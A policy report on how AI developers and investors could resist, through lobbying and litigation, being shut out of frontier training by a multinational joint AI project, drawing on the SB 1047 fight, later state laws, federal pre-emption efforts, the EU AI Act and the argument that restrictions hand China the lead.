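# How AI firms and investors shut out of frontier development could resist, politically and in court

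## Who would be shut out of frontier AI, and what they could fight

Frontier training means training general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Private companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, do most of it today. Since 2023, some researchers have proposed that several governments set up a single body to do this work together and forbid everyone else from doing it. In this report, a joint project is a body of that kind, and an excluded firm is a developer that may no longer do frontier training because of it.

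No joint project exists yet, but the companies it would exclude have already fought governments over rules far milder than a monopoly.

### Proposals for a joint project

The best-known label is "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory whose member countries jointly build and manage expensive instruments. People use it for schemes with little in common, including two that don't depend on shutting anyone out. The Centre for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* proposes computing infrastructure on which Europe could build its own frontier models and help its start-ups grow. Chatham House, the London policy institute, describes a research body that would need privileged access to the models of industry laboratories, which assumes that those laboratories keep operating.

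In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, sketches a version that could end in something closer to a monopoly. It would start with a small coalition of companies and countries and grow as members matched each other's commitments, with one company committing 1% of its computing power, a second doing the same, and the first then going to 3%. Slower and smaller developers would stay outside the scheme and continue their work. Brundage says that competing with the collaboration at the frontier "may or may not be illegal", depending on how far along things are.

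*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), unambiguously proposes a consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people can.) Training runs outside the consortium would be illegal above a set amount of compute, the processing power used to train or run models, often measured in total operations. The paper suggests a limit of 10^24 operations. Cloud companies would have to block larger runs, and member states would track advanced chips and restrict their export. Narrow systems, such as those for medical imaging or fraud detection, would stay legal. A companion proposal, *Taking control* (2023), pairs the consortium with a global compute cap and would also have it stop others from developing advanced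 AI illegally. Hausenloy and colleagues expressly leave aside whether their proposal is politically feasible.

A third model is Intelsat, the international organisation that governments founded to own a global satellite communications system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recommends it over CERN or the Manhattan Project because AGI's main uses will probably be commercial, not scientific or military. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) gives the most detailed design so far, though its author expects many of the specifics to be wrong. The United States and eight allies would found the project, and members would ban frontier training outside it. The project would hire one or more existing companies instead of building its own laboratory, and would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger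 than they could otherwise manage. Other companies could buy non-voting shares and collect profits.

The draft treaty attached to that design sets its threshold at 10^27 operations, a thousand times higher than MAGIC's. A researcher cited by Hausenloy and colleagues estimated that in 2023 probably about 30 actors in the world could have assembled enough compute to train a state-of-the-art model. A high threshold would shut out a few very rich companies, while a low one would reach developers well behind the frontier. The MAGIC paper proposes lowering the threshold over time as training methods become more efficient, so the number of excluded firms could grow each year.

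So far, governments have agreed to expand access rather than restrict it. IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026) reported an October initiative by 17 countries to widen researchers' access to advanced computing.

### Routes to exclusion

A firm could lose its place at the frontier by being refused a licence. Forethought's main text describes a ban, but its draft treaty amounts to a licensing system. A developer may exceed the threshold if the project approves and inspectors can verify that the new model will not be able to meaningfully automate AI research. The developer would need permission from its own competitor, but a refusal would at least give it a specific decision to contest.

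A compute cap does not single out any firm. Each firm can stay in business under the cap and try to get more from the same amount of compute, so its loss is harder to prove, and a government can more easily describe that loss as the result of ordinary regulation.

An outright ban covers a kind of system, regardless of how much compute was used to build it. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) supports this approach. Andrea Miotti also co-wrote the MAGIC paper. No company profits from a ban that binds everyone, but exempting one project changes the politics because those shut out can point to someone who benefits.

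In forced absorption, the most extreme case, the state takes over a company, or its chips, models and staff, and makes them part of the project. Because property changes hands, this gives the owners their most direct claim to a taking. A taking is a government seizure of private property, or a restriction severe enough to count as one, for which the US Constitution requires just compensation.

### Treaty, statute, order

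The legal form of an exclusion matters to a firm's lawyers as much as its content. The table lists the main ways to challenge an exclusion in US courts, since most of the firms likely to be excluded are in the United States.

| Instrument | Political remedies | Legal remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Lobby the Senate, where approval takes a two-thirds vote; press for reservations or later withdrawal | Constitutional challenge to the domestic law that enforces the treaty; investment treaty arbitration for foreign investors |
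| Statute | Lobby legislators; spend on elections; seek amendment or repeal | Constitutional claims over speech, property or due process; pre-emption, if it is a state law |
| Executive order | Lobby the White House; ask Congress to override it; wait for the next president | Claim that the president or agency lacked authority or skipped a required procedure; constitutional claims |
| Court order | Ask the legislature to change the underlying law | Appeal; request a stay in the meantime |

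Under pre-emption, federal law displaces state law on the same matter. In investment treaty arbitration, a foreign investor claims damages from a state before a private tribunal. An excluded firm may find it easier to sue a member government than the joint project itself, because international organisations commonly have organisational immunity, which protects them from suit in national courts.

A real project would need to combine several of these instruments. Hausenloy and colleagues expect national moratoria in the United States and a few other countries to come first, with a treaty built on top. In that case, the early fights would take place in national legislatures and courts, before there was any international body to sue.

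Executive action is the quickest way to shut a company out of frontier AI, and the United States has already seen a partial example. On February 27, 2026, after a contract dispute over military uses of Anthropic's models, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, which required no new law. Duffy, of the Council on Foreign Relations, read this as a power play meant to destroy the company. The declaration threatened Anthropic's customers and revenue, which a developer needs to stay at the frontier, but it did not forbid the company to train models.

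### Who would resist, and who might not

Smaller developers have divided interests. Most do no frontier training, so a high threshold would not affect their current business. But they would lose the chance to grow into frontier companies, and would depend on the project for access to the best models. Forethought's draft treaty invites companies as members only if they are worth more than $1 trillion.

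Developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, have more to lose. MAGIC's design rules out the spread of advanced models beyond the consortium, and Forethought's would require a two-thirds vote to release a model's weights. Either arrangement would conflict with efforts such as Project Tapestry, which the AI Alliance, a coalition for open AI development, launched to build frontier models across a network of institutions. According to AI Productivity's *AI Alliance Launches Project Tapestry to Build Frontier AI Through Global Coalition*, participants include national or public programmes from Switzerland, India and Singapore. Open-weight developers therefore have governments with a stake in their survival, which most start-ups lack.

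Venture funds make their money when a small company becomes a very large one, and a monopoly at the frontier removes the largest returns. That should make them the most reliable opponents of a monopoly, but Mike Masnick doubts it. In Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026), he points out that investors who furiously attacked the Biden administration's mostly voluntary AI policies made no complaint when President Trump asked AI companies for equity. On this view, they object more to losing influence than to state control. Their silence is weak evidence for this, and at least one of them, the venture investor and Trump adviser David Sacks, has warned publicly that nationalisation would speed up a fusion of corporations and government.

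Chip sellers could gain or lose. MAGIC would put their products under tracking and export controls. But Forethought's project might commit governments to buying very large numbers of chips in advance, and Brundage suggests that NVIDIA, the leading seller, could win sales that export controls would otherwise prevent. Sellers would then depend on one dominant customer.

Foreign shareholders in an American AI lab may have nobody representing them in the negotiations. Forethought would reserve 10% of the project's equity for countries that respect the ban, but that share would go to governments, not to private investors such as a pension fund in Oslo whose holding has lost its value. These investors could buy new shares in the project. They would also have the strongest motive to use investment treaties.

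The leading laboratories are the hardest to classify, because some of them would not be shut out. Brundage lists reasons for a company to join: protection from being nationalised or regulated out of existence, government money, and the prestige of being first a "national champion" and then an international one. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has sounded open to the idea. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked whether he would advocate a pause if every other big AI company agreed to one. *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) quotes him answering "I think so" and expressing a long-held hope that developers would collaborate scientifically as AGI approached. That commits Google to very little, since it depends on every other big company agreeing.

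A laboratory that wins the contract gains an interest in keeping its rivals out, because each exemption from the ban makes the contract less valuable and the project's lead smaller. It would also have the technical knowledge that governments need to judge whether an outsider's training run is safe, and an incentive to judge strictly. Forethought's scheme requires two-thirds of the votes to choose a contractor, and the United States would hold 52%, so laboratories would have to compete for the support of several governments, and the losers would join the excluded. On a smaller scale, one laboratory has already benefited quickly from a rival's exclusion. Dubach notes in *When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors* that on the evening the US government cut off Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network, though this does not show that OpenAI sought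 its rival's exclusion.

### The American argument over public ownership

Public ownership of AI companies became a topic of debate in US politics in 2026. President Donald Trump, the socialist senator Bernie Sanders and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, all favour some public stake, though they disagree on how large (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026). Sanders wants the public to own half the stock of the big AI companies, but according to Fortune (2026), the plan is unlikely to become law.

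In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders says the issue is who will own and control a technology that will affect everyone. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues that if AI executives are right that their products will wreck livelihoods on a vast scale, they can hardly call partial nationalisation unfair. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) treats AI as a weapon of mass destruction in private hands and proposes using the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president powers over industry, to take the companies without paying for them.

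Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) make a more conditional case in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. They argue that if investors give up on the two companies, the government should run their research like a national laboratory and their computing like a water or power utility. The companies may never earn a lasting profit, because frontier models cost a great deal to train and lose their value within months, while free competitors follow close behind. Investors had not given up when the essay appeared in August. Both companies had filed in June to sell shares to the public, amid talk of trillion-dollar valuations.

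In June 2026 Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, published a general case against both "hard" nationalisation of AI, meaning outright ownership, and "soft" nationalisation through equity stakes and profit-sharing partnerships. Thierer's first objection is that competition leads to discoveries planners cannot make. Some of today's leading AI firms were unknown a few years ago, and officials choosing which companies to support would not have found them. The second objection is that the companies would capture the officials overseeing them. Thierer cites the economist Alfred Kahn, who observed that a commission responsible for an industry's performance comes to identify the public interest with the companies it relies on. Kahn later ran the federal board that set airline routes and fares, and concluded that abolishing it was the only effective cure. Thierer predicts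 that favoured AI firms would use their position to shut out competitors. Thierer also argues that state direction would weaken the United States against foreign rivals, and that officials with a stake in AI companies would put pressure on them over their models' output. The precedent Thierer gives for such pressure is the government's special share in U.S. Steel, which the Trump administration used to stop the company closing a plant in Illinois. Thierer would prefer broad taxes and generally applicable regulation.

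The competition argument will not persuade people who want a joint project, because they regard competition as the danger. Forethought lists a temporary monopoly among its aims so that the developer can slow down. The argument about capture is harder for them to dismiss, because it does not depend on faith in markets and it applies to a body that picks its own contractor and rules on its competitors' applications. Some on the left share the worry in a milder form. *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, an essay on Bruce Schneier's website, warns that public shareholding would give the government a reason to remove regulations that hurt profits. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, makes nearly the same point about regulators who hesitate to lower the value of a company the state part-owns. Excluded firms could draw on both the left and libertarians.

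How strongly they would resist is harder to predict. The shareholding plans would leave the companies in business, and the order against Anthropic concerned customers, not training. The fullest record of AI companies resisting a law comes from SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models without excluding anyone. Firms facing the loss of their whole frontier business would presumably spend more fighting it than firms facing an extra cost. They might also have fewer allies, because a joint project, unlike SB 1047, would offer a monopoly to whichever laboratory won the contract.

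## Lobbying: the defeat of California's SB 1047 and the laws that followed

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and California's Senate passed it 32–1 in May. Over the summer, most of the AI industry turned against it. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the Assembly approved an amended version 48–16 on August 28, and the Senate then agreed to the changes 30–9. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29.

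### What the bill required

In its final form, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. It also covered fine-tuned versions of those models, meaning versions trained further on new data, if the extra training used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The 10^26 threshold was a hundred times the MAGIC proposal's and a tenth of Forethought's. In June 2024, no model reached it.

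Under the bill, a developer had to protect a model against theft, build the ability to shut it down, and publish a safety protocol before training it. Before release, the developer had to test whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Outside auditors would check compliance every year from 2026, and developers would have 72 hours to report safety incidents to the state attorney general. For a violation that caused harm or imminent danger, the attorney general could seek up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, and up to 30% for a repeat violation. If that computing cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million, in addition to any damages.

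The bill did not require a licence to train a model. Its ban on releasing dangerous models was the closest it came to exclusion.

Lobbying repeatedly changed the text of SB 1047, though not always as the lobbyists hoped. Early drafts let a developer avoid most duties by certifying, before training, that its model would have no hazardous capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection agreed in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) that the exemption was confusing and removed it, which put every covered model under the full rules. It also made outside audits compulsory.

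The August amendments mostly favoured industry. Legislators dropped a perjury penalty and a proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with one to take "reasonable care". Consumer Watchdog's *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor* traced changes made at this stage to suggestions from Anthropic. During the summer, legislators also removed a rule that would have required developers and operators of large computing clusters to publish uniform prices. Its removal might have hurt smaller firms, which buy access from both.

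### Who opposed it, and how

More than 150 organisations and individuals opposed the bill, outnumbering supporters by more than three to one in a Senate tally reported by Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California*. The tally counts Google and a five-person start-up equally, so it is better evidence of how many opponents were recruited than of how much influence they had. Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute, which backed the bill, attributed the turnout to venture capitalists, who could call on a network of AI companies.

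The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz had stakes in nearly 100 AI developers and used almost every method open to it to fight the bill. In the firm's *SB 1047 what you need to know with Anjney Midha*, one of its partners predicted that the bill would force most start-ups to relocate and crush open-source AI research in the United States. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, published in July, the firm's founders, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024), called bad government policy the greatest threat to start-ups, which they call "Little Tech". They promised to support politicians who helped start-ups and oppose those who did not, regardless of party. They also accused large companies of using regulation to lock out new competitors, an accusation that would fit a joint project much better than it fitted SB 1047.

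The firm also raised the prospect of a lawsuit. In a letter to Wiener on August 2, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued that the bill unconstitutionally burdened interstate commerce, reached beyond California's borders and was too vague to enforce fairly. Wiener had said the bill applied only to developers doing business in California, but the firm replied that it contained no such limit. The definition of a developer in the final text doesn't include one either.

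Y Combinator, which funds and trains early-stage start-ups, organised a letter that more than 130 founders signed. Supporters of the bill pointed out that hardly any of these companies would ever train a model costing $100 million. But many start-ups build their products on free models from larger companies and would suffer if those companies stopped releasing them. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* reports that Meta made this argument in a letter to Wiener in June. By then, users had downloaded Meta's open-weight model, Llama, more than 300 million times. The AI Alliance, which Meta and IBM launched, raised similar concerns in May and later favoured a veto. Google warned that California would become one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI.

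OpenAI joined the opposition in August and argued that rules for frontier models should come from the federal government. The commentary *SB 1047 final takes and also AB 3211* challenged the company to say whether it would support an identical federal bill. It also noted that OpenAI's opposition embarrassed those who had called SB 1047 a gift to OpenAI and other large companies.

Trade associations lobbied whoever would decide on the bill next. NVCA (2024), the venture capital association, wrote to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee shortly before her committee took up the bill. CalChamber told Assembly members in its *Floor Alert* (2024) that no changes could fix it. On August 27, a day before the Assembly voted, eight business and policy groups asked Newsom for a veto in a letter published as the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB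 1047* (2024). They objected mainly that the bill regulated the development of models instead of their misuse.

Academics disagreed about the bill. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, supported it, while *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) lists Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun among the bill's critics. LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, but he signed *Open Letter*, a public letter to Newsom, as a professor at New York University. The first name on the letter is Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor who had co-founded the AI company Databricks. The letter's central sentence is almost identical to one that Goldman quotes from an earlier letter by Andreessen Horowitz. Several of the firm's staff are among the 228 signatories, though this does not prove that the firm organised the letter.

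The opponents most useful to Newsom, a Democratic governor, were probably other Democrats. Zoe Lofgren, the party's senior member on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener on August 7 (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She said she rarely contacted the state legislature about its bills. Eight days later, she and seven other Californian members of Congress, including Ro Khanna and Anna Eshoo, wrote to Newsom. They argued that developers cannot fully control what people do with their products. Wiener's side answered in *Setting the Record Straight* that the members had misread the bill, for example by claiming that developers would have to follow federal testing guidance that did not exist. Under the final text, developers only had to consider such guidance.

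### Jail, kill switches and other people's changes

The Y Combinator letter, quoted in Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill*, warned that developers could "go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". At the time, the bill required companies to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, called the claim a scare tactic, because perjury means knowingly lying under oath and a wrong prediction is not a lie. California's perjury statute supports him. Andreessen Horowitz conceded that he was "generally correct" about the law, but said an executive who had to swear to the size of a speculative risk might fear prosecution for leaving something out. That is a fair worry about cautious executives, but a much smaller claim than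 Y Combinator's. The August amendments dropped the penalty of perjury and required only a signed statement.

The shutdown duty alarmed developers of open-weight models because nobody can recall a model once other people have downloaded it. An early draft did cover some copies outside the developer's control, including those held by operators of computing clusters. In June the Assembly committee limited the duty to derivatives that the developer controlled, but it also listed "a covered model" among the things to shut down, with no mention of control. Andreessen Horowitz used this gap to argue that the duty still covered downloaded copies. That reading was doubtful, because the same draft counted an unmodified copy as a derivative, so a downloaded copy was probably already exempt. The final text removed the doubt by adding the words "controlled by a developer", and the shutdown duty then gave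 nobody a reason to stop releasing open-weight models.

Opponents had a stronger argument about liability for other people's modifications. Under the final text, a developer had to test whether altered versions of its model might cause critical harm, and could not release the model if that risk was unreasonable. Responsibility passed to whoever fine-tuned the model only when the fine-tuning crossed the bill's high computing threshold. The Assembly committee itself doubted that developers could meet such a duty. It cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (fragments of text), while OpenAI's guidance indicated that about 200,000 tokens of fine-tuning could begin to change a model's behaviour. Yet the original developer would still be responsible for modifications that used nearly a third as much computing as the original training.

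Developers could not escape this liability by contract either, because the bill voided terms that shifted it to users. But the bill did soften the duty. It required only reasonable care, let courts compare a developer's precautions with those of its competitors, and excluded harms to which the model had not materially contributed. It also counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. This looks like a drafting slip, since it would leave out most of the modifications people were arguing about.

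Wiener replied that injured people could already sue any developer under ordinary negligence law, whereas only the attorney general could sue under the bill. Andreessen Horowitz answered that contracts with users usually block negligence claims for purely financial losses, so the bill did create new liability. Both points are sound. The firm overstated the bill's reach when it claimed that anyone who modified a covered model would be subject to the law, because the bill defined developers by how much training they did. But the firm was right that the July draft set no minimum cost for fine-tuning, and legislators added the $10 million minimum soon afterwards.

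In *Lies and deception*, Lovely accuses Andreessen Horowitz of winning through falsehoods, such as its claim that developers would have to prove their models could not possibly be misused. The draft bill required only reasonable assurance, which it expressly said did not mean certainty. Opponents did make false statements, but they also found real defects in the bill, several of which legislators corrected.

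### Did lobbying cause the veto?

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) gave reasons that only partly match the industry's. His main objection was that a law aimed at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. Y Combinator had also complained that computing power was a poor measure of risk, but Newsom's objection points towards a law covering more companies, including start-ups like those that had signed Y Combinator's letter. He rejected the idea that there was no problem to solve, and said that California might well need to act alone if Congress did not. He did not mention jail, shutdowns or open-weight models.

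Newsom's other objection, that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, was closer to the lobbyists' arguments. The eight groups that wrote on August 27 had also wanted legislators to target misuse. Academic critics had called forecasts of AI risk unscientific, and Newsom similarly asked for rules based on "empirical evidence and science". He also began his case by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

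Newsom may have needed little persuading. In May, before the campaign reached its height, he warned at an AI symposium about over-regulating. In September he told a conference run by the software company Salesforce that the bill could have "a chilling effect on the industry", according to ABC News' *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures*. Adam Kovacevich, who ran the tech industry coalition Chamber of Progress, had predicted a veto because the governor saw tech as a crown jewel of the state's economy.

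Public opinion does not explain the decision well. Polls commissioned by groups that favoured the bill found large majorities for it, while CalChamber's poll, which described the bill differently, found more opponents than supporters. Most respondents had probably heard little about SB 1047, so the wording mattered a great deal. The industry was also divided. Anthropic, which had withheld support until Wiener amended the bill, told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Elon Musk, who owned the AI developer xAI, endorsed it without much enthusiasm. Neither had an organised following comparable to the one the venture firms had assembled.

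Most likely, lobbying strengthened a preference Newsom already had, and letters from Democrats in Congress made it politically easier for him to act on it. The campaign had won amendments in the legislature but lost every important vote, so it then needed to convince only Newsom. Overriding his veto would have taken 54 votes in the Assembly, six more than the bill had received, and California's legislature had not overridden a governor in more than 40 years. Opponents of a joint project could likewise focus on the few people able to block it, such as a president who must sign it or the 34 US senators needed to defeat a treaty.

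### What survived in SB 53 and the RAISE Act

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts, including Fei-Fei Li, to advise on rules for frontier models. Their June 2025 report emphasised transparency, and Wiener built a new bill, SB 53, around it. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) records committee votes of 13–0, 13–0 and 6–0, all held before Wiener added the main transparency rules. Anthropic endorsed the bill, while OpenAI asked Newsom to let companies satisfy California's requirements by following federal or European commitments. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly one year after vetoing SB 1047.

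New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set penalties of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeated violations. Governors of New York often demand amendments before signing a bill, and in December Kathy Hochul used this leverage to bring the act close to SB 53. AI investors later spent heavily against the act's sponsor in the Assembly, Alex Bores, when he ran for Congress.

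| | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 | RAISE Act, with Hochul's amendments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main target | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in yearly revenue | Much the same as SB 53 |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | No | No |
| Shutdown capability | Yes | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
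| Maximum civil penalty | 10% of training compute cost; 30% for repeats | $1 million per violation | $1 million; $3 million for repeats |

The large developers gave up fairly little in these new laws. Most of them had already promised to publish safety frameworks and test their models, so the two acts mainly turned those promises into legal duties. The rules that could have kept a model off the market were gone, and a revenue test now protected start-ups however much they spent on training. A $1 million fine is also far too small to matter to a company with $500 million in revenue.

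### The campaign for federal pre-emption

CalChamber and OpenAI had both argued in 2024 that AI rules should be national. SB 1047 would have given way to any federal law that pre-empted it, but none existed. In 2025 CalChamber and OpenAI's allies in Congress tried to block state regulation without first writing national safety rules. In May the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years. In the Senate, supporters tied federal broadband money to compliance with the moratorium. Governors and attorneys general from both parties objected to losing their powers, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

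Supporters tried and failed again that autumn, through the annual defence bill. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. It also directed officials to identify burdensome state laws and withhold some broadband funding from the states that had them, and it called for a federal statute to replace those laws. The order made the Justice Department a powerful ally for companies in court, but it could not displace SB 53 or the RAISE Act by itself, because that would take a federal law.

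This campaign could hurt companies that a joint project later excludes. It rests on the claim that frontier AI is too important to national security and the economy for states to regulate separately. A federal government that accepted this claim could use it to justify a national monopoly, and a strong pre-emption statute would already have limited the power of state legislatures, where excluded firms might look for help. Companies seem to be betting that the federal government will remain friendlier to them than the governments of California and New York.

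### Mistral and the EU AI Act

In 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, the French developer Mistral argued that the law should regulate uses of AI instead of the underlying models. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, advised the company and held shares in it. In November, France, Germany and Italy, three of the largest member states, jointly opposed binding rules for those models and proposed codes of conduct, a position that favoured their own developers.

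They won part of what they wanted. The final act kept binding duties for general-purpose models, with stricter ones for models presumed to pose systemic risk because their training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 1047's threshold. Open-weight models below that level were exempt from some of the paperwork. In February 2024, weeks after the governments had agreed on the text, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, and several members of the European Parliament complained that a campaign for European independence had helped a large American company. By then Andreessen Horowitz had also led a large investment in Mistral.

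A single start-up with less money than its American rivals had influenced three governments, because they saw it as their best chance of having their own frontier developer. In negotiations over a joint project, a national champion that expected to be excluded could ask its government for the same protection, and that government might be able to refuse to join.

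## The argument that restrictions hand the lead to China

American companies make an argument related to Mistral's, that China will take the lead in AI if Washington restricts them. Some opponents of SB 1047 used this argument in 2024, and companies have since used it against controls on chips, open-weight models and the release of their own systems. Excluded firms would almost certainly use it against a joint project.

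### What the argument assumes

The argument has four premises: that China will keep developing frontier AI whatever the United States does, that the restriction will slow American developers, that losing the lead would be dangerous, and that no agreement could hold both countries to the same limits. If any of these is false, the conclusion doesn't follow.

There is good evidence that China intends to continue developing AI. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, reports that the country has gone "all in" on open-source AI and keeps innovating close to the frontier despite a shortage of compute. Whether China could take the lead is less clear. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, argues in a company statement that China cannot build more powerful models than the United States without American chips. If he is right, the danger of China taking the lead depends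 partly on what chips American companies sell it.

How much of their lead American developers would lose depends on the restriction. A long ban could use up a lead of several months, but a two-week safety test could hardly do so. A joint project might not slow development at all, since Forethought's version would fund much larger training runs. To use the argument against a joint project, an excluded firm would need to show that one organisation without domestic rivals would progress more slowly than several competing companies, and that Chinese developers would not slow down too.

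Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government could use better models to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. A lead of a few months would matter that much only if it became a lasting advantage. That could happen if better AI speeds up the development of still better AI. Otherwise, the country in second place reaches the same capability a little later.

Opponents who claim that no agreement is possible would need evidence that inspectors could not detect secret training, or that one government would refuse all inspection. Distrust between the United States and China is not enough, because verification exists for parties that distrust each other. Amodei himself thinks that effective safety testing would have to include China, and that limited cooperation against AI-made biological weapons may be possible because it is also in China's interest.

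If China joined a joint project with working verification, opponents could no longer credibly claim that it would continue alone or that no agreement could bind it. A slower pace would no longer give China the lead, though opponents could still argue that it might cheat or leave. Excluded firms could still use the whole argument against a project founded without China, such as Forethought's.

### The campaign against the AI diffusion rule

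In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI diffusion rule, which was meant to keep advanced chips from reaching China through other countries. Eighteen close allies could buy chips almost freely, most other countries could buy only limited quantities, and China and Russia remained cut off. The rule also required licences to export the weights of the most capable closed models, but exempted open-weight ones.

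Nvidia attacked the rule on the day it came out, saying it would squander America's technological advantage. Oracle warned it would hand most of the global market to Chinese competitors. In February Microsoft told the new administration that countries in the middle group would turn to China for their AI infrastructure. Anthropic supported the rule and wanted parts of it tightened, citing smugglers who had hidden chips in a fake pregnancy bump and among live lobsters. Nvidia dismissed those accounts as tall tales.

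On May 13, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. It said, much as the industry had, that the rule would have stifled innovation and offended dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. Lobbying probably helped, but President Trump, who was in Saudi Arabia that day, also wanted to sell chips to the Gulf states, and the rule would have limited those sales. The department was still trying to hold China back, and it warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break US export rules.

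The argument later helped to open the Chinese market to Nvidia's H200, an older chip than the company's best. According to a Bloomberg report summarised by Tom's Hardware, US officials concluded that Huawei could make a few million of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026, so withholding the H200 would achieve little. The administration decided in December 2025 to allow sales. In July 2025, Democratic senators had already objected to selling chips to China. Axios (2025) reported that they also criticised the administration for promoting American open-weight models, because they saw restricting those models as another way to slow China down.

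### The July 2026 fight over Chinese open-weight models

On July 16, 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding tests, and that Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights on July 27. Many American companies already depended on Chinese models. Connecticut Public (2026) reported that Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, had acknowledged building its latest product on an earlier Moonshot model.

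Washington had considered restrictions before. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes four ideas from 2025:

- The Commerce Department could put Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would effectively cut off American access without a licence.
- Security agencies could publish an advisory that discouraged companies from using the models.
- An executive order could let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches.
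- The Commerce Department could use its powers over supply chains against the models.

Officials who worried about stifling innovation stopped all four. By July 2026 some of those officials had left, and Kimi K3 revived the idea of a ban. The White House chief of staff and the treasury and commerce secretaries spent weeks debating what to do, according to New York Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. The options included sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers. A White House official denied that anyone had seriously discussed a blanket ban. The denial is compatible with the Times report, since none of these options would have banned every Chinese model outright.

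Nearly 200 American start-ups objected through the newly formed Little Tech Association. The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back* reports that they wrote to Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and White House science chief Michael Kratsios, asking for targeted safeguards instead of a broad ban. Y Combinator and the privacy company Proton signed. One member, Suhail Doshi of the start-up Particle, predicted that hundreds of companies would "instantly die" and that the survivors would have to buy from Anthropic.

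Larger companies published their own letter on July 24. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, Mistral, Palantir, IBM, Hugging Face and Andreessen Horowitz. The letter doesn't mention China, but the signatories warn that premature restrictions on open models could "drive innovation overseas". They also ask policymakers to keep "the frontier plural", a phrase that excluded firms could use to argue against a joint project.

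OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not initially sign the letter from Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, noted that these sellers of closed models would gain most from a crackdown. OpenAI had signed by the next day, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*. The final list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) has more than 270 companies and organisations, including Google, Amazon and SpaceX but not Anthropic.

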